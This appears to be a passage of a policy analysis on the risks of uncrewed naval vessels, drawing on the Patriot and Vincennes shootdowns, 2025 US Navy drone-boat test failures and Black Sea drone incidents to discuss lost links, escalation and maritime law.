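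The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered types from around the world and not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew had no warning of it. A second IFF mode might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

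The British findings suggest that the three safeguards that failed (the automatic identification, the IFF and the person in the loop) were less independent than Scharre describes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board concluded that this deprived the crew of a wider picture of the airspace, and thought it might also have made it harder to get the missing codes. The same poor connection therefore weakened the crew's judgement and may have weakened the IFF check. Losing the link to a USV could have a similar effect.

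On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed an American F/A-18 fighter. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had kept Patriot batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. Then, probably because of electromagnetic interference, one battery's display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The operator switched the system to "ready", but the battery was in an automatic mode, in which "ready" allowed it to fire at once. It launched a missile, which hit the fighter for reasons Army investigators could not establish.

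Commanders had responded to one accident by adding a step that then contributed to the next accident. An officer could make the same mistake with a USV by powering up its launcher as a precaution, without knowing that its software was set to fire at any target already on the list.

Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study (Hawley, 2007). Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendations. The assumption that operators catch nine errors in ten looks optimistic for crews like these.

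Patriot also faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If a USV met 4,000 harmless vessels for every enemy and labelled 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones hostile, it would flag four harmless vessels for each enemy. Even if it never missed an enemy, 80% of the vessels it labelled hostile would be harmless.

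The board recommended giving operators more control. It noted that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters. Patriot's crews had to decide much faster than an officer usually has to when facing a boat, so the shootdowns are a better guide to how a USV might defend itself against missiles than to how it might attack ships. But Patriot's operators were at least beside their equipment and could stop the system after each mistake. Scharre argues that without operators, the error that killed the Tornado's crew could well have happened again.

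### People also misfire

A person aboard the ship or supervising it remotely can still make the wrong decision. On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They warned it repeatedly by radio, got no answer and fired two missiles. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

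The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the flight accurately. The airliner was climbing through about 12,000 feet at 380 knots, but crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up. The F-14 label probably came from a single military IFF signal. The operator had aimed the IFF equipment at the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner automatically, so it may have picked up another aircraft on the ground. U.S. Department of Defense investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

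This is good evidence for letting software do more of the tracking, but weaker evidence for letting it decide to fire, because Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. A program with the correct altitude would still have had to decide whether an aircraft that was heading for the ship and not answering its warnings was a threat. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat. A second opinion like his can prevent a mistake only if it reaches the ship that is about to fire.

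People still make such mistakes. In December 2024 another American cruiser misidentified an American jet and shot it down, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

If software identified vessels ten times as well as in the opening example, it would mislabel only 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. The risk after losing the link would then be 1 in 100,000, the same as for the less accurate ship with its operators watching. Accurate enough software can therefore keep mistakes as rare as they would be with an operator, but it does not replace the operator's ability to stop a mistake from happening again.

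### A ship with no crew can wait

The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that the captain could hardly protect his ship and also clear up every ambiguity in that time. A USV has no crew to protect, so its commander could accept that it might be hit and order it to hold fire.

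If a ship's own sensors still work, waiting can give it time to correct an error even when the link is down. The British investigators thought that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A USV could also wait before firing on a boat that seems to be attacking, and turn away or jam the boat's radar in the meantime.

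But someone has to program the ship to wait, and commanders may not want to risk losing the vessel and its missiles. A USV may also be protecting a destroyer with hundreds of sailors, and holding fire would then put them at risk. The argument for waiting also applies only to self-defence. A ship ordered to hunt for missile boats needs a separate rule for how strong the evidence must be before it attacks.

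### Limits on where, when and what

A commander can also reduce the number of harmless vessels that the ship could attack by mistake. Suppose the ship in the opening example may fire anywhere in its patrol area for a week, during which it meets 700 harmless vessels. If the commander instead allows it to fire only for six hours, in a small zone where about five such vessels pass each day, it will meet 1.25 of them on average while it may fire, which is 560 times fewer. This reduction far outweighs the tenfold increase from losing the link.

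Limits on area and time work well without a link because the ship can apply them on its own. But the ship must know the time and its position, and an enemy who falsifies GPS signals may make it wrong about both. Conditions can also change after the commander sets the limits. Stumborg and colleagues list a mission's length and area as a separate risk because either can invalidate the assessments made beforehand. For example, a ferry company might reroute its ships through the permitted area, and nobody could change the limits while the link was down.

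A limit on target type is less dependable, because it gives the trawler no protection once the software has labelled it a missile boat.

A commander could also limit how many missiles the ship may fire before it receives a message from an operator. This would not prevent the first mistake, but with a limit of one missile each, the ten ships with the shared fault could fire ten missiles at wrong targets instead of 40. The launcher only has to count the missiles fired, so the limit would hold even if the ship had the wrong target, time and position.

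## What has gone wrong so far, in tests and in war?

No public case matches the example of a USV firing a missile at a trawler. In the known failures, uncrewed boats stopped, started, collided or drifted ashore, and there is no public evidence that software chose a target in any of them. Most of the boats were small, and many probably had a remote pilot. Those in the American tests were almost certainly unarmed. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. According to *Project Maven* (Manson, 2026), a book about the Pentagon's use of AI, Replicator's creators were still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel in mid-2025.

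### Boats that stopped, May 2025

In April 2025, the Navy office that buys uncrewed vessels praised a demonstration of the software controlling boats from BlackSea, one of its suppliers, as "a major step forward", according to an August report by Reuters. A month after the demonstration, the Navy tried to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a combat ship off California, and more than a dozen failed to carry out their missions. Holliday and colleagues (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* that these boats, which were using Anduril's Lattice as their autonomy software, rejected their inputs and automatically idled.

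Idling was a fail-safe, a response programmers had chosen in advance for when something went wrong. It worked in that no boat ran off at speed, but it left more than a dozen adrift near the other vessels in the exercise. Navy personnel worked through the night to clear them, towing boats ashore until 9 a.m. the next day. Other crews may not see a small, disabled boat in the dark. COLREGS requires a disabled ship to show two red lights, one above the other, but exempts vessels shorter than 12 metres.

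Messages were probably reaching the boats, since a boat has to receive an input before it can reject it, and the failure came when the software rejected messages it should have accepted. Restoring or duplicating the radio link would not have helped.

Four sailors wrote an unusually blunt warning in the Navy's routine follow-up report, which the Journal saw. They complained of continuous security and safety violations and wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software's configuration. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely. The warning and the Navy's statement could both be true, since the sailors were writing about what might happen if the boats went out again with the same settings.

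The number of boats may have contributed. Aditi Kumar was second in command at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. In *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a Brookings Institution panel discussion, she said that complexity rises sharply when the number of systems being operated passes 30. The May test had slightly more than 30. If she is right, a trial with five or ten boats can go well and still reveal little about how one with 30 would go.

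Anduril answered the Journal's article and other critical reports in a blog post that admitted "we do fail … a lot". Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports the company's argument that large trials combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. Anduril's example was a software fault, almost certainly the one in the May test, that forced crews to tow several uncrewed vessels ashore and that the company fixed before testing resumed. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reported that Anduril also called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests and suggested that competitors were behind the stories.

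The point about large trials is fair. The "tiny fraction" is less convincing, because the thousands of tests include tests of the company's aircraft and other products, and a single failed test can mean a dozen boats stopping together. In May, roughly four boats in ten failed. Fixing the fault also doesn't address the sailors' other complaint, about how the company had dealt with the military.

### A boat that started, June 2025

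On 23 June, support boats were towing several of BlackSea's GARCs, uncrewed boats about five metres long, out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. Some boats in the test had autonomy software from Anduril, and others had a rival product from the defence contractor L3Harris. The engines were in neutral and the autonomy mode was off, because nobody was supposed to enable it until the boats were well out to sea.

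Then one of the boats with L3Harris software, still tied to the towboat, lurched forward. Manson reports that its autonomy mode had come on and required it to stay 80 metres away from all other objects. The boat sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water. A harbour tow line is normally much shorter than 80 metres, so the software was probably applying a rule that the rope made impossible to follow, which might explain the boat's movements.

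The boat then turned back and headed for him at speed, for reasons that are still unclear. A second captain put his own vessel in the way while a third towboat pulled the man out. He had no serious injuries. This took about three minutes, and he had no way to take control of the boat he was towing.

The Navy blamed "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" and halted the activity for a safety review. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. According to Manson's later account, investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled a safety lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company.

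Opening the lock only made a change of mode possible, so something else still had to turn the autonomy mode on. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that the cause was a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. The L3Harris software may already have been requesting control, with only the lock preventing it from taking over. That would explain how one mistaken message could be enough to activate the autonomy mode, but this is a guess, because the source gave no such detail.

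This accident would not have happened if the link had been lost, because the mistaken message could not have arrived. Work on lost-link behaviour therefore covers only part of the danger, since a ship also needs protection from its own control station while the link is working.

After the accident, engineers added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands of this kind, and made each boat display its mode prominently. The button suits a boat leaving harbour, because people are alongside to press it, but it would be less useful as a lock on a missile launcher. A launcher unlocked by hand before the ship sailed would stay unlocked for the whole voyage, but if an operator could unlock it by radio, they could also do so by accident, which is the problem the Navy had in June. Requiring separate messages from two operators would at least prevent one person's mistake from unlocking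 it.

### Two boats collide, July 2025

In July the Navy held another test off California to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat ran into its starboard side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the makers as the rivals Saronic and BlackSea. The stalled boat looks like Saronic's Corsair and the other like BlackSea's GARC, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The second boat hit a wave just before the impact and appeared to continue on course afterwards.

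The stall would have done little harm if the other boat had gone around. COLREGS requires a vessel under power to keep clear of one that cannot manoeuvre. The GARC's sensors may have missed the Corsair, its software may have failed to react, or a person may have been steering it badly. The public evidence does not show which of these happened, or whose autonomy software either boat was using. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Reuters' anonymous source attributed this accident, like the one in June, to a mixture of software failures and human error.

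The idle boats in May were only a potential hazard to others, but the July collision shows how quickly a stopped boat can lead to an accident. At 25 knots, a boat covers 80 metres, the margin in the June boat's software, in about six seconds. An operator busy diagnosing the stalled boat is unlikely to notice and react in that time.

A stalled boat could broadcast its position so that the others keep out of the water around it. But this relies on the radio and software of a boat that has just failed, so the control station should also be able to mark the boat's position, or slow every boat nearby with a single order. Stopping them all would be simpler, but in a busy shipping lane that would recreate the problem from May.

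### The paused contract

After the July collision, the DIU indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, two people told Reuters. Neither the DIU nor the Pentagon explained why. L3Harris would not discuss the contract, but Toby Magsig, who runs its autonomy business, said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

Reuters did not name the contract. It may have been the one L3Harris (2024) announced when the DIU chose the company to build a prototype that could command hundreds or even thousands of uncrewed craft at once. Public evidence connects L3Harris's software only with the June boat, so the timing alone does not show that the Pentagon blamed the company for the collision.

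Kumar spoke at Brookings the day after Reuters published its report. She said the department was "blowing up some boats", but "that's what testing is". She has a point, since a programme in which nothing fails is probably not testing hard enough, but losing boats is different from endangering people. The June accident happened in a marina before the boats had reached the test area, and the man in the water was there only to tow.

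Responsibility in the June incident was also divided. BlackSea had built the boat, L3Harris had written the autonomy software, and the operator who sent the message worked for neither company. Kumar said Replicator had raised the question of who would own and maintain the command-and-control software in the long run, and that the Pentagon still had to settle it. Until the Pentagon does, it may be unclear who is responsible for a fault in how two companies' products work together.

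### Live warheads on neutral shores, 2026

The Black Sea war has produced more dangerous failures, because the boats there carry explosives and nobody is standing by to tow them home.

On 20 March 2026, an armed AEGIR-W boat, made by the American company Sierra Nevada Corporation, washed up on a beach in Ünye, on Turkey's Black Sea coast, where local people found it. Turkish Navy specialists established that it was still operational and carrying a warhead, so they had it towed about four kilometres offshore and blew it up, Yaylali (2026) reported in Defense News. The AEGIR-W is less than ten metres long, carries up to 300 kilograms, has a range of 500 nautical miles and can run autonomously or under remote control. Yaylali does not report which mode this one was in, who launched it or why it went astray.

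It was the fifth out-of-control naval drone to turn up on Turkish shores since September 2025. The earlier ones were Ukrainian Magura-family boats. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many boats were launched, which is a military secret, and how many others sank unseen.

Turkey is about 140 nautical miles from Crimea at its closest. A boat moving at half a knot would take nearly 12 days to drift that far. Lost-link timers run for seconds or minutes, but a warhead can stay armed for as long as the boat floats, unless designers add a second timer to disarm it.

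In May, a fisherman found a sea drone in a coastal cave on the Greek island of Lefkada. It resembled a Magura and had explosives aboard, according to a Greek military source quoted in *Greek minister says mystery drone from a 'foreign state'* (Martin, 2026). Lefkada is off western Greece, so the boat can hardly have drifted there from the Black Sea, and someone must have brought it into the Mediterranean. A maritime security source told Reuters that it might have been part of a larger shipment, or might have drifted off course after a signal failure. The location is also uncertain, because Greece's defence minister said the drone was recovered outside Greek territorial waters, which does not fit with a coastal cave. The incident shows that live explosives reached a country outside the war, but it is weak evidence about lost contact.

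### The explosion in Constanta

The evidence for a lost link is much better in the case of a Ukrainian naval drone that turned up in the Romanian port of Constanta on 5 June 2026. It was tangled in a floating barrier used to contain oil spills, and it exploded at about 10:30 that morning. The authorities had already cleared the area, and nobody was hurt.

Ukraine's navy said the boat lost control during a mission because of enemy electronic warfare, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine confirms naval drone reached Romania due to enemy EWs measures* (2026). Romanian authorities also said its communications had been jammed at sea. Both governments had reason to blame Russia, but Ukraine was also admitting that one of its weapons had ended up in a friendly country's port. A month earlier, Ukraine had been the suspected owner of the Lefkada boat, over which Greece made a formal diplomatic protest.

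The boat carried a Starlink terminal and a set of antennas along each side of its deck. Some of those antennas probably served a separate radio link. If so, either the jamming blocked both the main connection and the backup, or the two shared a weakness.

It is harder to explain how the drone got about three nautical miles inside the harbour entrance. The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026) notes that it must have come through a channel about 240 metres wide and then a gap only 18 metres wide behind a pier. The official account implies that it drifted. Wind and current could have carried it there, but that would have been quite a coincidence, and the engine may have been running for part of the way.

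Ukraine's warning probably mattered more than anything programmed into the boat. Romania's president said that Ukrainian sources had told their Romanian counterparts in advance that the boat was out of control. The Romanian authorities still did not know whether other boats were coming. McGrath and Ghirda (2026) reported in *No one hurt in maritime drone explosion* that the authorities sent helicopters to search, texted alerts to residents and evacuated more than 1,300 people from beaches. Romanian forces had destroyed another sea drone two days earlier.

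A navy can give such a warning only if it knows it has lost control. If Ukraine's operators were steering the boat by remote control, as Ukrainian crews usually do, they would have noticed the loss quickly. If an autonomous ship went astray while keeping radio silence, the warning could come hours late, and by then the ship could be anywhere within a wide area.

### What to do with the warhead

The boat in Constanta apparently destroyed itself, though what set off the charge is not public. A self-destruct charge makes sense in open water, where it keeps a boat out of enemy hands and removes a drifting hazard, but beside a pier it endangers people and property. Designers could program the boat to check its position and not detonate near a coast, but this would fail if the enemy was also interfering with GPS.

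Leaving the warhead live is no better, because it could have exploded and hurt the people who found the boat in Ünye. A third option is to make the warhead permanently inert after a set time without contact. The enemy might still capture the boat, but the warhead could no longer explode.

Navies accepted a rule like this for mines in 1907. The Hague Convention on submarine mines prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. The rule was not written with drone boats in mind, and it is debatable whether it covers them, but the underlying problem is much the same. Drifting mines have also been a hazard in this war, and by June 2026 the Romanian navy had neutralised nine of them.

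A time limit of this kind would make it harder to keep fighting under jamming. An attack boat whose warhead went inert an hour after losing contact could not hit a target two hours away. The commander could set each mission's limit a little longer than the planned trip. An eight-hour limit for an attack expected to last six hours would still have disarmed a boat long before it could drift across the Black Sea.

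### The boat beside the gas platform

On 20 August 2026, the Romanian coastguard spotted a sea drone a few hundred metres from the main platform of Neptun Deep, an offshore gas project in the Black Sea. Several hundred people were working there. Romania sent two F-16 fighters, which disabled the boat with cannon fire, and army specialists then blew it up, according to Ars Technica's *Fighter jets help destroy Russian drone boat near European offshore gas platform* (2026).

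Romania accused Russia of sending the boat to the platform, but the accusation does not establish intent, and there was no public proof that week of lost control either. The boat's closeness to a valuable target is suspicious but not conclusive, because the Constanta boat had also ended up near a fuel terminal, and both governments called that an accident. Any records aboard the boat at the platform might have settled the question by showing its last orders and when it received them, but the cannon fire and the controlled explosion probably destroyed them.

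### How far this applies to larger ships

The incidents in California and the Black Sea are a poor guide to how often a ship like Seahawk would fail. Most of Ukraine's boats are remotely controlled, cost close to $250,000 each and often make one-way attacks, so their designers have little reason to pay for long-term reliability. The Navy's new medium vessels cost about 160 times as much and have to return from their missions.

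A failure would also have different consequences on a large ship than on a small boat. Support boats can tow a five-metre GARC home overnight, but a ship like Seahawk needs a tug, which could take days to reach it in the middle of the Pacific. A large ship is easier for other crews to see, but would do far more damage in a collision. It could also go much further if it kept sailing after something went wrong. The Navy requires its new medium vessels to have five times the range of the boat that reached Ünye.

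The faults themselves may carry over more directly, because larger vessels also combine products from different companies. In autumn 2026, Anduril and the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai ran Lattice together with HD Hyundai's navigation software on a 368-ton vessel near Long Beach, California. The trial lasted about three and a half hours and included changes of mission and emergency responses to system failures, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*. The vessel was much bigger than the boats that stopped in May 2025, and the companies reported success. But a planned failure during a short demonstration is easier to handle than an unexpected one, and controlling one ship does not test what happens when more than 30 vessels operate at once.

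## Could an uncrewed ship start or worsen a confrontation at sea?

A USV can alarm a foreign navy even when its software works as designed. Suppose the USV in the patrol box loses its link and continues its patrol. A foreign frigate is crossing the box slowly, and the USV's next leg takes it almost straight toward the frigate. When the USV is ten nautical miles away and closing at 20 knots, the frigate hails it on VHF channel 16, which ships monitor for calls and distress messages, but nobody answers. The frigate's captain has about half an hour to decide whether the USV is attacking, has a fault, or was sent by a government to make a point.

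COLREGS can make this harder. If the USV approaches from the frigate's right, the frigate must give way and the USV must hold its course and speed. A USV that obeys the rules will therefore keep coming, as an attacker would. The captain can test for an attack by turning away. An attacker will follow, while a USV on a patrol leg will probably carry on past. But the USV may turn towards the frigate by coincidence if the leg ends at that moment or the lost-link behaviour sends it to a rendezvous.

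An uncrewed ship's silence is more worrying if harmless uncrewed ships usually answer. Suppose 1 in 100 uncrewed ships that approach like this is attacking, and attackers never answer. If 90% of the harmless ones are also silent, only about 1% of silent ships are attackers. If 10% of the harmless ones are silent, about 9% of silent ships are attackers.

The captain might also fire at a lower risk because nobody is aboard the USV. If sinking a harmless crewed ship would be as bad as being hit, it makes sense to fire only when an attack is more likely than not. If sinking a harmless uncrewed ship is one-twentieth as bad, a risk of about 5% is enough to justify firing. At 9%, the captain would hold fire against a crewed ship but sink the USV. These numbers are invented, and a real captain could also fire warning shots or move away, but they show why a captain may be more likely to fire on an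 empty ship.

### Why the risk may rise

Panter, a former US Navy officer, argues in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* (2023) that uncrewed ships may worsen a crisis, although many naval officers assume they calm one because they carry no sailors. He describes a moral hazard, like that of an insured person who takes more risks. A navy that thinks it has little to lose may send its uncrewed ships closer to another country's coast or defences, and that country may think an attack is coming.

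Intent is also hard to judge. If the USV enters another country's territorial sea, the government operating it can blame the software, and the other government has no good way to check, so even an honest explanation may sound like an excuse. Panter notes that a government could send ships it cannot recall to run a blockade, forcing the other side to fire first or back down. To the frigate's crew, a ship that had lost its link by accident would look much the same as one sent this way.

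The USV's owners can misjudge the situation too. If their ship stops responding just as a foreign frigate approaches, they may suspect the frigate of jamming or hacking it when the real cause is a fault such as a loose cable. Technicians can examine an aerial drone when it lands a few hours later, but a ship may be weeks from port, and its owners may spend that time wondering whether the loss of contact was the start of a war.

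On a crewed ship, a captain can answer the radio, apologise, slow down or point the guns away. An uncrewed ship can do only what programmers prepared it to do, and may not recognise a warning shot as a warning. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The paper concludes that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a crisis.

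Other pressures could make a small incident grow. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that missiles give a large advantage to the navy that attacks effectively first. Both the United States and China would then have a reason to strike early if they thought a battle was coming. Uncrewed scouts are tempting first targets because sinking them would blind the other fleet. Panter adds a nuclear danger. Even unarmed sonar vessels might find so many of a country's missile submarines that it fears losing its ability to retaliate.

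*Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a summary from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), likewise identifies ways uncrewed systems could increase deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation, but also notes that a commander with no crew to protect may wait longer before using force. The Forge, an Australian military education site, criticised a CNA report on the subject as largely conceptual and lacking supporting cases. Panter admits that navies have used uncrewed ships too little to allow conclusions based on evidence.

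### Why the risk may fall

The best evidence that attacks on uncrewed ships may be less likely to escalate comes from aircraft. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard.

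These cases differ in more than whether anyone was aboard. Lin-Greenberg (2022) tried to isolate the effect of having a crew in *Wargame of Drones*. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them 30 minutes to respond to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost a drone, and the other three lost a crewed aircraft with four people aboard in an otherwise identical scenario. All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the drone teams did. One drone team agreed that it would not go to war over a Predator drone.

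Seven teams is a small number, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

But the same restraint can encourage attacks. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a drone when they expected no retaliation. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a 2016 survey, measured both effects. Its 259 American respondents answered questions about a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

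| Action in the dispute | Support if it involves a drone | Support if it involves a crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send the aircraft, with a 50% chance of losing it | about 52% | about 42% |
| Shoot down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| After losing one, shoot down the next enemy military aircraft | 23% | 64% |

As a rough illustration, if these percentages were the chances that a government would act, an encounter would lead to a shootdown and then retaliation about 17% of the time with a drone (0.72 × 0.23) and 29% with a crewed aircraft (0.45 × 0.64). Drones would be safer per encounter, but total retaliation would rise if they led to more than about 1.7 times as many encounters. Willingness to send the aircraft was only about 1.2 times as high for drones, which suggests less retaliation overall. But a navy that buys dozens of USVs and keeps them at sea for months could easily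 have more than 1.7 times as many encounters.

Support for retaliation may also depend on the country. Among 263 people surveyed in India, support for retaliation after losing a drone was much higher than among Americans, and not significantly lower than after losing a crewed aircraft. The researchers thought India's long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir might explain this. Neither sample was representative.

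According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg now expects drones to lead to more frequent but generally less intense confrontations. The same seems most likely for small uncrewed boats, but it is less clear for a missile ship. His players described the Predator, which cost a little over $4 million, as mostly disposable. The Navy's new medium vessels cost about ten times as much without missiles, and an enemy who captured one might also get its missiles and encryption equipment. One player said that losing a very sensitive aircraft could justify sending special forces or bombing the wreckage.

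The argument also assumes that the only loss is a machine, but people on the other side may die if the USV rams a fishing boat or fires at one. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 security experts in 48 teams a crisis of this kind. In the scenario, an American carrier group near Taiwan faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats, and in the second round the group's new AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among the boats' crews. The teams then had to plan a response to China, which was either escalating or trying to preserve the status quo.

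After the misfire, 65% of the teams that had begun with calming measures chose aggressive ones, as did 94% of the teams that had begun aggressively. Every team experienced the misfire, so the study cannot measure its effect, and the weapon was protecting a crewed fleet. Still, the results suggest that many people who start cautiously will not stay cautious once an autonomous weapon has killed someone.

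### The seizures of 2016 and 2022

Governments have already had to deal with the seizure of uncrewed craft at sea. On 15 December 2016, the survey ship USNS Bowditch was recovering two underwater drones in the South China Sea when a Chinese navy ship launched a small boat and took one. The ships were in international waters about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines, according to Cronk's Pentagon account, *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The Pentagon said the drone was lawfully measuring the water's temperature, saltiness and clarity. DW's *China to return drone to United States* reported that China said it had taken the drone to protect passing ships.

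China handed the drone to the destroyer USS Mustin five days after seizing it, near the site of the seizure, according to PBS's *China returns U.S. underwater drone seized in South China Sea* (2016). The two governments still disagreed about whether the seizure was lawful. But a Chinese spokeswoman praised the "quite smooth communication channels" between the two militaries, according to *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure*, a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News.

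Iran seized American surface drones twice in 2022. They were Saildrone Explorers, unarmed craft about seven metres long. On the night of 29 August, a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guards began towing one in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy sent the patrol ship USS Thunderbolt and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the drone after about four hours. On 1 September, an Iranian frigate picked up two more in the Red Sea. Two American destroyers responded, and Iran released the drones the next day, though the US Navy said their cameras were missing. Iran said it had been trying to prevent an accident.

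Nobody died in any of these incidents, and all of them ended within a week without an exchange of fire. This supports the view that leaders can let an incident pass when it involves only a machine. But the seizures are also evidence that uncrewed vessels are more tempting to seize, since taking a crewed American vessel would have meant detaining its sailors.

American crews were also close enough to respond quickly each time. In the middle of the Pacific, another navy could tow a USV away before an American crew arrived. A lost link would give that navy a better excuse, because a ship that does not answer its radio can look abandoned. China and Iran both said they were acting for safety even without that argument.

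### Is an uncrewed ship a warship?

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States follows but has not ratified, defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a country's armed forces, carries the markings of a warship, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and has a crew under military discipline. An uncrewed ship can easily meet the first two conditions, and an officer elsewhere could be in command. A strict reading of the crew requirement excludes a ship with nobody aboard, but a government can argue that the operators at the control station are its crew.

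A lost link weakens that argument, because the operators can no longer control the ship. But the ship's status as a warship probably depends on which officer is responsible for it, even when that officer cannot reach it. Otherwise it would stop being a warship every time its radio failed, which would be strange.

Warship status matters partly because no other country may board or seize a warship on the high seas in peacetime. Government ships on non-commercial service have the same immunity, so an unarmed USV that surveys the ocean might have it without being a warship, if it counts as a ship. In 2016 the United States claimed this protection for the underwater drone by calling it a "sovereign immune vessel". Valencia argues in *South China Sea* that drones may lack immunity and are therefore inviting targets for capture.

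Under the traditional rules of naval warfare, only warships may carry out attacks at sea. A navy that puts missiles on an uncrewed surface vessel therefore needs it to count as a warship. A survey drone does not need that status to be protected.

Other rules assume that someone is aboard to follow them. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* cites the duties to keep a look-out and to help people in danger at sea. A coastal country may order a foreign warship out of its territorial sea if the ship breaks local law and ignores a request to comply. A USV that has lost its link may be unable to interpret the request, and a coastguard could easily think it was refusing.

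### When may either side use force?

The frigate's captain may use necessary and proportionate force to stop an attack that is under way or about to happen. Silence and a steady course are weak evidence of an attack. Sinking the USV is easier to justify as proportionate because it has no crew, but that does not make sinking it any more necessary if the frigate can move away.

The captain may also be wrong to think that no one is aboard. Panter expects a long period in which some vessels that look uncrewed will carry a few people. Even the newest ships could do so, because section 130's ban on living space applies only to the first MASC vessels. A frigate that fires at a ship that seems empty could kill technicians, and their government may not believe it was a mistake.

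The law is less clear on what the USV's owners may do after losing it. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single military ship could justify self-defence. That ship, the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts, had a crew, and no international court has decided whether sinking an uncrewed ship would be enough. Even if it were, the response would have to be necessary to prevent further attacks and could not be revenge for the lost ship.

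### Agreed signals

The simplest remedy is for the USV to answer the frigate's hail with a recorded message, which its software could play automatically. The message would identify the ship, warn that nobody is aboard, and ask others to keep a certain distance. The USV could also turn away from foreign warships earlier than COLREGS requires, before it has to hold its course. Neither measure needs a working link or another country's agreement, though the message would break radio silence.

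But a rule requiring every ship to answer would make silent ships look much more dangerous. In the earlier example, if only 1% of harmless ships stayed silent, about half the silent ships would be attackers. A USV whose radio had failed could then be in greater danger than it is today. It would need a second signal that doesn't use the radio, such as a distinctive pattern of lights.

An uncrewed ship that has lost only its link can still manoeuvre, so showing the two red lights of a disabled ship would be misleading. A new signal for a lost link would be more accurate, but it would reveal to everyone nearby that no operator was watching, and might encourage them to seize the ship. Sending the same "uncrewed" message whether or not the link works would be safer.

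The frigate also could not verify a signal about who is in control. CNAS's 2024 report says that other navies can check things such as a vessel's position, markings, lights and day-to-day behaviour, but cannot readily tell whether software or a remote operator is steering, or what the ship will do if attacked. The report recommends building agreements around what navies can check, because neither side would trust promises about the rest. A rule that uncrewed ships must stay two miles from foreign warships would therefore be more useful than a promise that they will not fire.

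### Warning other navies about a lost ship

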